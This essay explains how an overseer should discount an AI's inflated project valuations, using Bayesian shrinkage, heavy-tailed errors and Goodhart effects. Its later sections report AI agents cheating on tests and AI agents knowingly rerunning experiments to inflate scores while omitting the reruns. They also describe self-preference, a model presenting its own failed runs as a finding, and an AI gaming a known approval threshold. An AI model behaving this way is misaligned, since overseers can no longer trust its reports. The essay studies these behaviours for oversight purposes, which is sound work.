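Dawid was uneasy about his result, arguing that the usual normal priors assume an unreasonable amount of knowledge. Senn explains that stating m and τ exactly is like having already measured thousands of comparable treatments almost perfectly, so nine more noisy measurements add nothing. An overseer with a record of 20 past proposals knows far less. In a comment on Senn (2013), *Dawid’s Selection Paradox*, Dawid adds that when someone chooses what to estimate by optimizing over the data, the answer can become far more sensitive to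 the choice of prior.

Senn's remedy is to assume that the true values of the proposals in one search vary around a shared average, which is itself uncertain. Suppose each search covers one kind of project, such as warehouses, and that half of the variance in true values is between kinds of project and half is among projects of the same kind. If the other estimates in the search average $2 million, Senn's formula discounts the $20 million estimate to $6.9 million after a search of ten projects and $6.1 million after a search of 100. If the other 99 estimates average $8 million, the discounted estimate is $10.5 million, because this kind of project is probably better than most.

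In this version the number of proposals does matter, because each one provides some evidence about the kind of project. But it makes no further difference that the $20 million estimate was the highest. *Revisiting the apparent discrepancy between the frequentist and Bayesian interpretation* (2025) likewise traces the simple "no correction" rule to priors that treat the true values as independent.

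Dawid's argument also assumes that the AI chose using estimates the overseer can see. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, simulated a company that launches a product change only if it scores well on two measures, but reports and shrinks only one of them. When the true effects on the two measures were strongly correlated, ordinary shrinkage reduced the estimate far too much. Passing the second test was also evidence that the change worked, but the formula didn't include it. If the AI also screened the $20 million project for, say, customer demand, $8.5 million may be too low.

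### One project valued many times

The argument fails if the AI can repeat a valuation until it gets a good one. Yekutieli (2008) shows this in *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* with an example about students. Their abilities have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the errors in their test scores also have a standard deviation of 1. A college admits everyone who scores above 0. A professor who meets an admitted student with a score of 1 should predict an ability of 0.5, which is what the basic formula gives.

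Yekutieli's second case is like letting every student retake the test until they score above 0 and showing the teacher only that last score. For a student with a score of 1, the right prediction is now 0.10. The college turned away most of the weak students, but here they all eventually pass, so a passing score is much weaker evidence of ability.

Yekutieli thinks Senn's drug example probably belongs with the second case. With two treatments that measure 0 and 2, treating it that way would lower the predicted effect of the better one from 0.4 to 0.16. But the 0.16 figure assumes someone remeasures the same two treatments until the second comes out ahead. An AI that values many different projects once each is more like the college.

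Mudd and colleagues make the same distinction for product tests at Meta. A good prior is enough when a company tests many different changes once each and launches the winners. If it tests one change repeatedly and counts only the successful tests, it also has to correct for that selection.

Dawid's argument does not protect an overseer who takes estimates at face value. In a simulation of 100,000 effects, Yekutieli put ordinary 95% intervals around the raw estimates. These intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time overall, but only 65% of the time for the 932 effects that stood out. Intervals based on the correct prior contained the true value 95% of the time for those 932 effects.

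Suppose the AI values one project ten times, with independent errors, and reports the highest figure. The error in that report averages $6.2 million instead of zero. For a reported $10 million, the basic formula gives a discounted estimate of $4.9 million, but the correct estimate is about $3.2 million. For a reported $20 million, the estimate falls only from $8.5 million to $8.3 million. An error large enough to produce that report is rare in any single valuation, and ten attempts make it nearly ten times as likely whether the project is worth $6 million or $10 million, so the extra attempts barely change the estimate.

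The overseer can avoid the problem by asking for all ten valuations and using their average. If the errors are independent, the average has an s of only $1.3 million.

### Discounting twice

Suppose the company's record contains only past winners, each the best of 100 proposals. A regression line through their estimates and outcomes already gives the right prediction for the new project, $8.5 million, because the line is the same for winners as for random picks, as Senn's simulation shows. An overseer who then subtracted the average overstatement of $8 million would be left with $0.5 million, and would turn down nearly every project.

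The same thing can happen if the overseer first subtracts the $8 million by which past winners fell short on average and then applies the basic formula to the remaining $12 million, which gives $5.6 million. The AI may also have shrunk its estimate before reporting it. If it reports $8.5 million and the overseer shrinks that again, the project appears to be worth only $4.3 million.

A record of winners can also make the discount too small. In this example, the true values of past winners average $6.5 million, with a standard deviation of $2.5 million. An overseer who used these figures as the prior, with s still at $4 million, would get an estimate of $10.3 million. That is too high because the formula assumes that errors average zero, while the winners' errors average $8 million. The overseer can fit the regression line to winners alone, but m and τ should describe all the proposals the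 AI considered.

### Errors that the proposals share

Hu and Tang extend the basic model to candidates that share part of their error. In their experiments, every new version of an instruction competes with the same current version on the same test questions, so luck on those questions moves all the measured gains together. For business projects, the shared error might come from a single forecast of demand. The discounted estimate is then:

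m + h(y − a) + g(a − m)

Here, a is the average estimate in the search. The factor h is τ² divided by the sum of τ² and the variance of each proposal's own error. The factor g is the same except that its denominator also includes K times the variance of the shared error, so g is close to zero in a large search.

Suppose half of the error variance in the running example is shared by all the proposals. The average overstatement from a search of 100 falls from $8 million to $4.9 million, because a shared error doesn't change how the proposals rank. The project's discounted estimate is $11.5 million if the 100 estimates average $2 million, but only $8.4 million if they average $8 million, because the AI has then probably overestimated everything.

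This is the opposite of Senn's version, where a high average suggested that the whole group was good. The overseer can't tell from the estimates alone which explanation is right, so they need outcomes or a test that doesn't depend on the shared assumption.

### What happened when AI systems improved themselves

In Hu and Tang's main experiments, Alibaba's open Qwen models rewrote their own instructions for sorting questions, sorting bank customers' messages and solving school math problems. The final scores were far too high when the system reused only 16 test questions, and much more accurate when it reused 256.

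The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but after that only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the version they were meant to replace. Most proposals were therefore harmful, and a harmful proposal needs a lucky score to be accepted. For changes accepted in the first round, the model predicted an average overstatement of 9.0 points with 16 questions, close to the actual 9.1. Its predictions were much less accurate for individual combinations of model and task, including one where it predicted 7.0 points and the actual overstatement was 12.9.

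When the same 16 questions were reused across rounds, the current version's score was inflated by an average of 7.6 points in the first three rounds and 13.6 points after round ten. But the gain from each later change was overstated by 5.2 points, less than the 9.7 the model would predict for fresh questions. A new version has to beat a score that already includes some luck, which Hu and Tang suggest acts as a hidden hurdle.

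That may be why stricter acceptance rules didn't help. The simple rule accepts the best new version if it scores higher than the current one. Hu and Tang compared it with a Bayesian threshold calibrated on pilot runs, and with a rule that picks a version on half the questions and confirms it on the other half. For single decisions on fresh questions, the Bayesian threshold beat the simple rule by 0.77 points, mainly by accepting fewer changes. Over whole runs with 16 reused questions, it finished 2.1 points behind the simple rule, and the confirmation rule was 1.6 behind. Neither difference is statistically clear, but there is no sign of a benefit.

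Two widely used tools for improving instructions, GEPA and MIPROv2, had the same problem. With 16 questions, GEPA appeared from its scores to gain 18.8 points on the bank messages, but the real gain was 1.2. When it started from its own best earlier result, it appeared to gain 25 points on each sorting task, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1. MIPROv2 appeared to gain 5 points on the bank messages, but its instructions were 1.6 points worse than the original.

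Where GEPA's overstatement was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times what the model predicted from the number of candidates GEPA had kept. GEPA had already used the same questions to decide which candidates to keep, and the model doesn't count that earlier selection.

Hu and Tang also compared ways of estimating how much a run had really gained. The table shows the results, in percentage points, for runs with 16 reused questions. The fresh tests score both the original and the current instructions on questions that weren't used in the selection.

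| Method | Extra evaluations | Average error | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the reused questions | 0 | +10.8 | 15.5 |
| The same score, with shrinkage | 0 | +0.7 | 10.7 |
| Fresh test with 16 questions | 32 | 0.0 | 10.7 |
| Fresh test with 64 questions | 128 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Fresh test with 128 questions | 256 | −0.1 | 4.4 |

Shrinkage nearly removed the average error, but only because it overcorrected on one task and undercorrected on the others. The 64-question test did far better and used a tenth of the resources that the search did. Even so, its typical error of 5.7 points was almost as large as the average real gain of 6.2 points, so a useless change could easily look like a good one.

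### Leaderboards

Public rankings of AI models also involve shared errors, since every model answers the same questions. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated in *SOTA or Luck?* how much this kind of selection inflates the top scores. They repeatedly drew random samples of 268 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 software tasks, and ranked the 173 systems on each sample. They measured how far each sample's winner scored above its result on the full test, then scaled the difference down to allow for the smaller samples. This method preserves the shared errors and needs no prior.

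The two leading systems both scored 79.2%, which the correction lowers to 78.3%. Seven of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025 were smaller than this correction. The method also places 13 systems in a leading group whose order the test can't determine.

Across 14 benchmarks, the correction to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. The largest correction was for a benchmark with 81 models and only 50 tasks. A benchmark with 208 models but 805 tasks needed a correction of only about 0.5 points. The number of competitors is therefore a poor guide to the correction unless one also knows how precise the scores are. Halving the inflation in the top score takes about four times as many tasks.

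To check the method, Xu and colleagues ranked the models on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them again on the other half. The correction cut the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 to 0.73 points. It can overcorrect when one model is far ahead. It also does not account for models trained on the test questions, or for developers who submit many versions and publish only the best.

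### What to ask the AI to disclose

*A selection bias conflict and frequentist versus Bayesian viewpoints* imagines a drug company that publishes only its successful experiments, and asks whether it should reveal the rest. An overseer has good reason to want everything, because what the AI leaves out can change the discount. Where possible, the information should come from the system's logs, since an AI's own summary may omit attempts that it discarded. The overseer should ask for:

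- **The estimates for every proposal it scored**, including those it dropped. If only the number is available, the overseer can at least check whether $20 million is plausible for a search of that size.
- **Every valuation of the recommended project.** The $20 million might be the highest of them, the latest or the average.
- **The data and assumptions that the estimates share**, such as a forecast of demand.
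- **Any other criteria that affected the choice**, since passing them may be evidence in the project's favor.
- **Any discount it has already applied.**
- **The number of rounds that reused the same data, and a result on data that no round used.** Hu and Tang recommend reporting this result with its standard error, next to the score used for selection.

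## Adjusting the discount when an estimate is extreme

The basic formula reduces a $20 million estimate to $8.5 million, but an estimate that high would be very rare if true values and errors both followed normal curves. A few projects may be far better than the rest, which would make the 58% discount much too large, or the AI may occasionally make an enormous mistake, which would make it too small.

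### Exceptional projects and faulty estimates

Suppose 5% of proposals are exceptional, meaning their true values have a standard deviation of $15 million instead of $3 million. Their average is still $2 million, so they include large losses as well as large gains. The AI's errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of $4 million as before.

The overseer first works out how likely it is that a proposal with a $20 million estimate is exceptional. Estimates of ordinary proposals have a standard deviation of 5, and estimates of exceptional ones have a standard deviation of √(225 + 16), or 15.5. The height of a normal curve at a distance d from its mean is proportional to exp(−d²/2v²)/v, where v is its standard deviation. An estimate of $20 million is 18 above the mean, so the heights are:

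- Ordinary: exp(−324/50)/5 = 0.00031
- Exceptional: exp(−324/482)/15.5 = 0.033

An exceptional proposal is therefore about 107 times as likely as an ordinary one to get an estimate near $20 million. Ordinary proposals are 19 times as common, which makes the odds 107 to 19, or an 85% chance that this one is exceptional. The basic formula values it at $18.8 million if it is exceptional and $8.5 million if it is ordinary. The discounted estimate is the weighted average:

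0.85 × 18.8 + 0.15 × 8.5 = 17.3

Now suppose instead that every project is ordinary but 5% of the AI's estimates are faulty, with errors that have a standard deviation of $40 million. The AI might have misread a unit or counted the same revenue twice. Faulty estimates have a standard deviation of √(9 + 1,600), or 40.1, and the height of their curve at 20 is exp(−324/3,218)/40.1, or 0.0225. That is 73 times the height for sound estimates, so the odds are 73 to 19, or a 79% chance of a fault. A faulty estimate carries almost no information (B is 0.006), and the project behind it is worth about $2.1 million on average:

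0.79 × 2.1 + 0.21 × 8.5 = 3.4

The table repeats the calculation for other estimates, in millions of dollars.

| Estimate | All normal | 5% exceptional projects | 5% faulty estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 4.9 | 5.1 | 4.8 |
| 15 | 6.7 | 8.6 | 6.0 |
| 20 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 3.4 |
| 30 | 12.1 | 28.1 | 2.2 |

The choice of assumption hardly matters for estimates up to about $10 million, but above that the results diverge quickly. If estimates can be faulty, the discounted estimate peaks at about $6 million and then falls, so a project the AI values at $20 million is worth less after discounting than one it values at $10 million. Ranking proposals by the AI's estimates then picks the wrong one, although it is safe under the basic model when the estimates are equally reliable.

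A small share of unusual cases is enough to produce these results. If only 1% of projects are exceptional, the $20 million estimate is still worth $13.8 million. If only 1% of estimates are faulty, it is worth $5.8 million.

An overseer may well face both problems. If 5% of projects are exceptional and, independently, 5% of estimates are faulty, the discounted estimate is $11.5 million. That figure mostly averages two very different possibilities. There is a 53% chance that this is an exceptional project with a sound estimate, worth about $19 million, and a 36% chance that it is an ordinary project with a faulty estimate, worth about $2 million. The chance that it is worth between $9 million and $14 million is only about 10%.

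The size of the search still doesn't change the discount for a given estimate, but it changes which estimates reach the overseer. If 5% of estimates are faulty, the highest of 10,000 will be around $124 million, and the project behind it will be worth less than $3 million on average. The project with the highest estimate among only four proposals would be worth about $3.7 million. If 5% of projects are exceptional instead, the larger search pays off well, with a highest estimate of around $49 million for a project worth about $46 million.

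### When the estimate and the prior conflict

Bayesian statisticians treat this as a conflict between the prior, which puts the project's value near $2 million, and the estimate, which puts it near $20 million. *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution* (O'Hagan and Pericchi, 2012) reviews about 50 years of work on such conflicts. Models that use normal distributions settle them with a compromise that can be inconsistent with both sources. The $8.5 million figure has this problem because it is 2.2 standard deviations above the average project and requires the AI to have made an error of 2.9 standard deviations.

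In models with heavy tails, as the conflict between the prior and the estimate grows, one of them usually loses some or all of its influence on the result. Philip Dawid gave general conditions for this in 1973. Roughly, the source with the heavier tail loses influence, because large departures from its center are less surprising. The overseer therefore ends up believing the estimate if true values have the heavier tail, or back at the prior if errors do.

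Tweedie's formula shows how fast this happens when errors are normal. It sets the discount at s² times the rate at which the density of estimates falls, so everything depends on the tail of true values:

- **Normal tail:** the rate rises steadily with the estimate, so the discount keeps growing.
- **Exponential tail:** the rate is constant, so the discount stops growing. Very high estimates all lose the same number of dollars.
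- **Power-law tail:** the share of projects worth more than x falls in proportion to x^−α. The discount is then roughly s²(α + 1)/x, where x is the estimate's distance above the prior mean, and it shrinks toward zero.

With α at 2 and s at $4 million, the power-law discount is about $1 million for an estimate $50 million above the prior mean and about $0.5 million for one $100 million above it. If instead the errors have the power-law tail and true values are normal, the same formula, with τ in place of s, gives how far the discounted estimate lies above the prior mean. With α still at 2 and τ at $3 million, an estimate $50 million above the prior mean would be discounted to just over $0.5 million above it.

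The mixtures in the running example consist of normal curves, so they don't strictly have heavy tails. They behave as if they do only over the range an overseer is likely to see. With 5% faulty estimates, the discounted estimate eventually starts to rise again, but an estimate of $1 billion would still be worth only $7.6 million.

O'Hagan and Pericchi warn that the proofs cover fairly simple models, not the complicated ones statisticians routinely use. But the simple theory is enough for one estimate of one project.

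### Evidence that a few ideas are exceptional

Some of the best evidence for heavy tails in true values comes from Microsoft's search engine Bing. *A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018) examined 1,505 Bing experiments, which averaged about 20 million users each. The main measure was the share of searches in which users found what they were looking for. The middle half of the measured effects spanned only 0.036 percentage points, but the largest was a gain of 1.5%. That span was less than 0.6 standard deviations, compared with about 1.35 under a normal curve. Practitioners put the value of a 1% gain at hundreds of millions of dollars, so a few outliers can account for much of the testing program's total benefit.

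In their 2019 overview, Azevedo and colleagues show how this affects the discount. They use a Student t prior, a bell-shaped curve with power-law tails, whose parameters are close to their estimates from the Bing data. It has 1.3 degrees of freedom, which correspond to α. With tails this heavy, the variance is infinite, so there is no true τ to put into the basic formula. For comparison, they plot a normal prior chosen to roughly match the mean and variance in the data.

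The table applies both priors to a typical Bing experiment, with a standard error of 0.022%.

| Measured gain | Standard errors from zero | Discounted, heavy-tailed prior | Discounted, normal prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.054% | 2.4 | 0.010% | 0.021% |
| 0.081% | 3.6 | 0.050% | 0.031% |
| 0.150% | 6.7 | 0.142% | 0.059% |

With the normal prior, an overseer keeps about 40% of every measured gain. With the heavy-tailed prior, the overseer keeps less than a fifth of a gain that most researchers would call statistically significant, because typical changes do almost nothing and a result of that size is probably luck. But the overseer keeps about 94% of the largest gain in the table, which is nearly seven standard errors from zero and so is very unlikely to be luck. An overseer who used the normal prior would overvalue middling ideas and badly undervalue the best ones.

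This also affects which changes are worth launching. If launching is free, Azevedo and colleagues calculate that the company should launch any change whose estimated gain is at least 0.47 standard errors above zero, far below the usual threshold of about 2. If a launch costs as much as a 0.01% gain is worth, the threshold rises to 2.39. If it costs five times that much, the threshold rises only to 3.61, because estimates beyond that point mostly reflect real gains.

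There are two reasons not to apply these numbers to an AI's business proposals. First, Azevedo and colleagues warn against extrapolating their results to smaller or newer products, let alone to something like anti-poverty programs. Second, the noise in these experiments is close to normal because they randomly assign millions of users, but the errors in an AI's valuations may not be close to normal.

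Faulty experiments were a problem even at Bing. For example, if a test sends some users to the new page through a redirect, the redirect slows the page and makes it look worse than it is. Azevedo and colleagues point out that if true effects were normally distributed and a few experiments were faulty, a researcher could wrongly conclude that true effects had a heavy tail. They dropped every experiment that showed signs of trouble, which makes their conclusion more credible, but faults that left no sign could remain.

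### When the highest performers are not the best

Heavy-tailed errors have the opposite effect. In 2012, Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu published a model in which the most successful performers are not the most able. Liu and Tsay explain in *A normative theory of luck* (2023) that success in this model depends on ability and on a process that reinforces early luck, such as word of mouth. People differ much more in how strongly this process helps them than in ability. The top performers therefore tend to be those with the strongest reinforcement, and those just below them have the highest average ability.

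Liu and Tsay illustrate this with data on 8,297 acts in the US singles chart from 1980 to 2008. After an act reached the top 20, its next single peaked between 40 and 45 on average. Acts that peaked between 22 and 30 had the best predicted result for their next single. This fits the model, although chart position doesn't measure talent, and a huge hit may be hard to follow for other reasons.

*When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) gives an exact condition for the simplest version, in which half of all firms have a skill of 1, half have a skill of 0, and each firm's performance is its skill plus luck. Among firms that perform above some threshold, the share that are skilled falls back to 50% as the threshold rises if, and only if, luck has a long tail. With a long tail, luck that exceeds a very high level almost certainly exceeds it by any given fixed amount, so skilled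 firms are barely more likely than unskilled ones to clear a very high threshold.

The effect appears well before the limit. If luck follows a t-distribution with one degree of freedom, 67% of firms with performance above 1 are skilled, but the share falls to 59% above 3 and 53% above 10. If luck is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the share rises from 76% above 1 to 94% above 3.

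Log-normal errors also have a long tail. They arise when many uncertain factors are multiplied together, as in many valuations. An AI may value a company by multiplying the size of its market by its expected share, its profit margin and several years of growth. If the AI is too optimistic about all of them, the errors compound.

Denrell and colleagues also simulated repeated selection, replacing the worst 10% of 50 firms in every period. When each firm kept the same long-tailed luck throughout, the share of skilled firms rose at first and then fell back toward half. When firms drew new luck in every period, with the same long tail, the share kept rising. Passing many rounds of screening is therefore good evidence only if the rounds have separate errors. If an AI puts a proposal through ten checks that all use the same revenue forecast, passing all ten is about as much evidence as passing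 one.

### Heavy-tailed errors in AI training

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove similar results about training AI systems. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Developers often train a language model to produce answers that score highly with a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people would prefer. The reward is the answer's true value plus an error, like the AI's estimate of a project's value.

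One of their theorems concerns selecting only answers whose reward exceeds a threshold. It assumes that errors are heavy-tailed and independent of true values, and that true values have a sufficiently lighter tail. Heavy-tailed here means that when the sum of two independent errors is very large, it is almost always because one of them is very large. Under these assumptions, as the threshold rises without limit, the average true value of the selected answers returns to the average for all answers, so the benefit of selection disappears.

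A high reward can come from one huge error or from an unusually good answer with a moderate error. The proof shows that the huge error is much more likely if errors have a heavier tail than true values. A companion theorem covers errors whose tails fall off faster than any exponential curve, as a normal curve's do. With such errors, the average true value of the selected answers rises without limit if true values have no upper limit. The overseer's faulty estimates and the basic formula show the same contrast on a small scale.

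Developers usually try to prevent this by penalizing the trained model for moving too far from the original one. Kwa and colleagues show that this penalty doesn't guarantee good results when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed. A model could behave normally almost all the time and very rarely produce an answer with an enormous reward. Its average reward could then be arbitrarily high while the penalty stays close to zero and its answers are no better than the original model's.

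To see whether real reward models have this problem, Kwa and colleagues tested two open models, one with 30,000 random strings of text and the other with both random strings and 16,000 texts written by a language model. The rewards mostly looked light-tailed, though one test on random strings was ambiguous. They also searched directly for text with extreme rewards and found only small gains. These results suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed too. And the reassuring theorem assumes that errors are independent of true values, which Kwa and colleagues think is probably false in practice.

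An AI's project valuations could easily contain more extreme errors than these rewards, since a typo in a spreadsheet can inflate a value a thousandfold. The errors considered here are accidental, but an AI that shapes its proposals to score well could produce similar ones far more often.

### A discount that adapts to the estimate

Mudd and colleagues, who work at Meta, propose a method between the normal and heavy-tailed approaches, called Bayesian hybrid shrinkage. The basic formula uses one τ for all proposals. Their method multiplies τ² by a separate factor λ for each experiment, and estimates λ partly from that experiment's own result. The shrinkage factor becomes:

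B = λτ²/(λτ² + s²)

λ increases with a result's distance from the prior mean, so the method shrinks results near the mean strongly and shrinks distant results less. Averaging over all possible values of λ would give a Student t prior like the one for Bing. Mudd and colleagues use only the most probable value, which makes the calculation fast enough for a company running thousands of tests.

Two settings control how freely λ can vary. If both are set to 4, the running example's estimate of $10 million falls to $4.3 million, a little below the $4.9 million from the basic formula. The estimate of $20 million falls only to $12.4 million, because λ rises to about 2.4.

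In simulations, ordinary shrinkage did best when its prior was right, but the hybrid was more robust when the prior was wrong, for instance when true effects had heavy tails. Mudd and colleagues also tested the methods on 167 real experiments that the company had run twice. The hybrid's average absolute error was 21% lower than that of the raw estimates and 10% lower than that of ordinary shrinkage. Its 90% intervals had 91% coverage, so the larger discounts on small effects did not make the intervals too narrow.

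But the method assumes that s is right for every experiment, so an extreme estimate can only raise the probability that the project is exceptional, not the probability that the estimate is faulty. If 5% of estimates were faulty, the right answer would be $3.4 million, and moving from $8.5 million to $12.4 million would be a step in the wrong direction.

### Telling the cases apart

Each estimate is the sum of a true value and an error, so past estimates alone can show a heavy tail but not whether it comes from the true values or the errors. The overseer has to find out what happened when earlier estimates were extreme, or look for a fault in this one.

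Bing's testing system raises an alert when a result looks too good to be true. Kohavi and Thomke (2017), in *The Surprising Power of Online Experiments*, write that these alerts usually mean a bug. In 2012, though, a new way of displaying ad headlines, an idea managers had ignored for six months, triggered an alert. The measured 12% rise in revenue was real and worth more than $100 million a year in the United States alone. In another case, tiny changes to text colors produced surprisingly good results, so Bing repeated the experiment with 32 million users and got similar results.

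By contrast, an extreme result at the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, came from a bug. *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that the foundation tested a donation box with rounded corners and measured an effect of −15%. Staff found this implausible and asked a statistician, who noticed that the share of users seeing the new box had drifted between 50% and 100% when it should have stayed at 50%. An overseer could not have told from the size of these results that the 12% was real and the 15% was not.

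Random error can explain some absurd estimates without any hidden fault. Kohavi and colleagues also examined a published claim that rounded buttons raise clicks by 55%. It came from only 919 visits, and its standard error was about 26%. If such changes typically have effects of around 1%, as their experience suggests, the basic formula reduces the 55% to less than 0.1%. Their own three experiments, with more than 7 million users in total, gave a combined estimate of 0.2%, which was not clearly different from zero.

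When the noise is less visible, checking the estimate for faults can be very useful. In the case where 5% of projects are exceptional and 5% of estimates are faulty, the discounted estimate is $11.5 million. Suppose an independent check of the AI's data and arithmetic catches 90% of faults and never raises a false alarm. If the estimate passes, the discounted estimate rises to $16.4 million, and if it fails, the project is probably worth only about $2 million.

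A record of outcomes for extreme estimates would be even better, but most organizations have very few of them. If 5% of projects are exceptional, only about one estimate in 160 is above $20 million, and there is an 88% chance that a record of 20 estimates contains none. If instead 5% of estimates are faulty, about one in 61 is above $20 million, and the chance of having none is 72%. Even with their large collection of Bing experiments, Azevedo and colleagues measured the slope of the tail from just 30 observations, and they warn that outliers can easily distort a slope measured this way.

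Suppose the overseer finds three past estimates of this size, and all three projects turned out well. If the overseer initially considered every possible fault rate for extreme estimates equally likely, there is still a 20% chance that the next one is faulty. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 50%.

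## Discounting when the AI shapes proposals to score well

The corrections so far assume that errors are accidental. They don't allow for an AI that adjusts a proposal, or the valuation behind it, until the estimated value reaches $20 million. An AI might do this because its search rewards high estimates, because it judges its own work leniently, or because it has learned what the overseer will approve. Past errors may then be of little use in predicting the error in the next estimate, and how much the overseer can infer about the proposal's true value depends on whether the inflation is the same every time.

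### Uniform and uneven inflation

Suppose the AI adds $6 million to every estimate. An overseer who knows this can subtract $6 million, apply the basic formula and lose nothing. A regression line fitted to past outcomes makes the same correction automatically. Doubling every estimate would be just as harmless. The overseer can undo any inflation that follows a known rule, as long as the rule never turns two different honest estimates into the same reported figure.

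Now suppose the AI adds $12 million to a random half of its estimates and nothing to the rest. The average inflation is still $6 million, but a reported $20 million could be either an honest estimate of $20 million or an honest estimate of $8 million with $12 million added. In the running example, honest estimates average $2 million with a standard deviation of $5 million, so an honest $8 million is about 317 times as common as an honest $20 million. The report is therefore almost certainly inflated, and shrinking the honest $8 million gives a project value of about $4.2 million. Subtracting the average inflation from the reported $20 million and then shrinking gives $6.3 million, which is too high.

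Even $4.2 million is right only on average. A few of these projects have an honest estimate of $20 million and are worth $8.5 million, but the overseer can't tell which. The overseer will also rarely know the share of inflated estimates, which the calculation requires. Even if the AI inflated only 1% of estimates, there would still be a 76% chance that this one was inflated.

Inflation can vary widely between AI models. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks, but only 26.1% without cheating. Cheating included finding published solutions online and reading the answer from the test system's files. The average pass rate was about 1.6 times the honest rate, but one model didn't cheat, while cheating multiplied some models' pass rates by as much as five. Dividing a 40% pass rate by 1.6 gives 25%, but the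 honest rate could be anywhere from 8% to 40%.

### When the AI optimizes the estimate itself

Goodhart's law originally held that a statistical pattern tends to break down when people start using it to control something. *Goodhart’s Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment* illustrates it with a bounty on rat tails in colonial Hanoi, which led rat catchers to cut off the tails and release the rats to breed.

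An AI can do something similar with a project. Suppose the first draft is worth $5 million and its estimate is accurate. A better design would add $1 million to both the value and the estimate, while assuming faster sales growth would add $3 million to the estimate and nothing to the value. An AI that looks for whatever raises the estimate most will choose the second kind of change. After five such changes, the project is still worth $5 million, but the estimate is $20 million, which the basic formula reduces to $8.5 million. After fifteen, the estimate is $50 million, which the formula reduces to $19.3 million.

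Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). A large "gold" reward model stood in for human judges, and they trained smaller "proxy" models on its ratings. They then selected answers that a proxy rated highly and checked them with the gold model. As selection became stronger, the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. When they generated many answers and kept the one with the highest proxy score, the gain in the gold score closely followed this curve:

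d(α − βd)

Here d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far selection has moved the answers from the model's usual ones, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at d = α/β. A fixed shrinkage factor can't reproduce this rise and fall, because the shrunken estimate still increases with the score.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave two AI agents, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a better way of training language models. When they struggled, both repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a useless method more likely to look good by luck. Any search for the best result has this effect, but the transcripts show that both agents recognized the repeats would falsely inflate their scores and ran them anyway.

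Fable 5 claimed an improvement, but its method produced none. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the gains of a published human method. That fell to 15% after Epoch AI excluded the part that didn't count and allowed for slower training. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Owen and Bye are unsure whether the models were cheating, confused or incoherent. In any of these cases, an overseer would need to correct the figures but couldn't do so from the write-ups.

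A commenter on *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment* points out that when errors are random noise, people who choose the highest estimate still do better on average than people who optimize less. That no longer holds on the falling part of Gao, Schulman and Hilton's curve, where more optimization makes the result worse.

Another commenter defends quantilizers, a proposal by the researcher Jessica Taylor. A simple quantilizer picks at random from, for example, the top 10% of candidates instead of taking the highest. Any candidate is then at most ten times as likely to be picked as it would be in a random draw from all candidates, so a trick that appears in one candidate in 10,000 has at most a one in 1,000 chance of being picked. The post's author replies that milder optimization reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. It also gives up some value whenever the highest-rated candidate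 really is the best.

### When the AI overrates its own work

An AI can inflate an estimate without trying to score well. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and the models preferred their own output to better human work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round of these tests, in which GPT-6 Astra missed its own mistake. It set a limit too low in an experiment, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, and then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

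More capable models won't necessarily solve this. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce self-preference and sometimes made it worse.

Self-preference does the most damage when the AI compares its own proposals with other people's. Suppose it adds $5 million to its estimate of each of its own proposals. Its warehouse, worth $9 million, is then valued at $14 million and ranks above a staff project worth $12 million. Shrinking both estimates toward the same mean by the same factor leaves them in the wrong order, so the overseer needs a separate correction for each source.

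To measure the preference, the overseer could have the AI value 20 of its own finished projects and 20 of the staff's, without showing it the outcomes. If s is $4 million, the difference between the two groups' average errors has a standard error of about $1.3 million, or somewhat more if luck affected the outcomes. A $5 million preference should be easy to detect. Repeated valuations of the same project would not reveal the preference.

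If the preference is stable, a regression line fitted only to the AI's own projects will correct for it. One line will not be enough if the AI overrates some kinds of project much more than others, such as those where it makes mistakes it can't recognize.

### When the AI wants approval and knows the discount

Suppose training has rewarded the AI for getting projects approved, and it knows both the basic formula and the project's $10 million cost. An estimate has to reach $24.2 million for the discounted estimate to reach $10 million. If the AI faces no penalty for exaggerating, it can report $24.2 million for every project. The report then carries no information, and the projects are worth $2 million on average, the prior mean. A harsher discount doesn't help, because if the overseer lowers B from 0.36 to 0.2, the AI can report $42 million instead.

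In practice, a large exaggeration may be harder to support or more likely to be caught. Frankel and Kartik study this case in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2022). In their model, people who supply data differ in how much they manipulate it, and the decision maker can't see these differences. Everyone manipulates more when the decision maker gives the data more weight. The decision maker can commit in advance to a rule for using the data.

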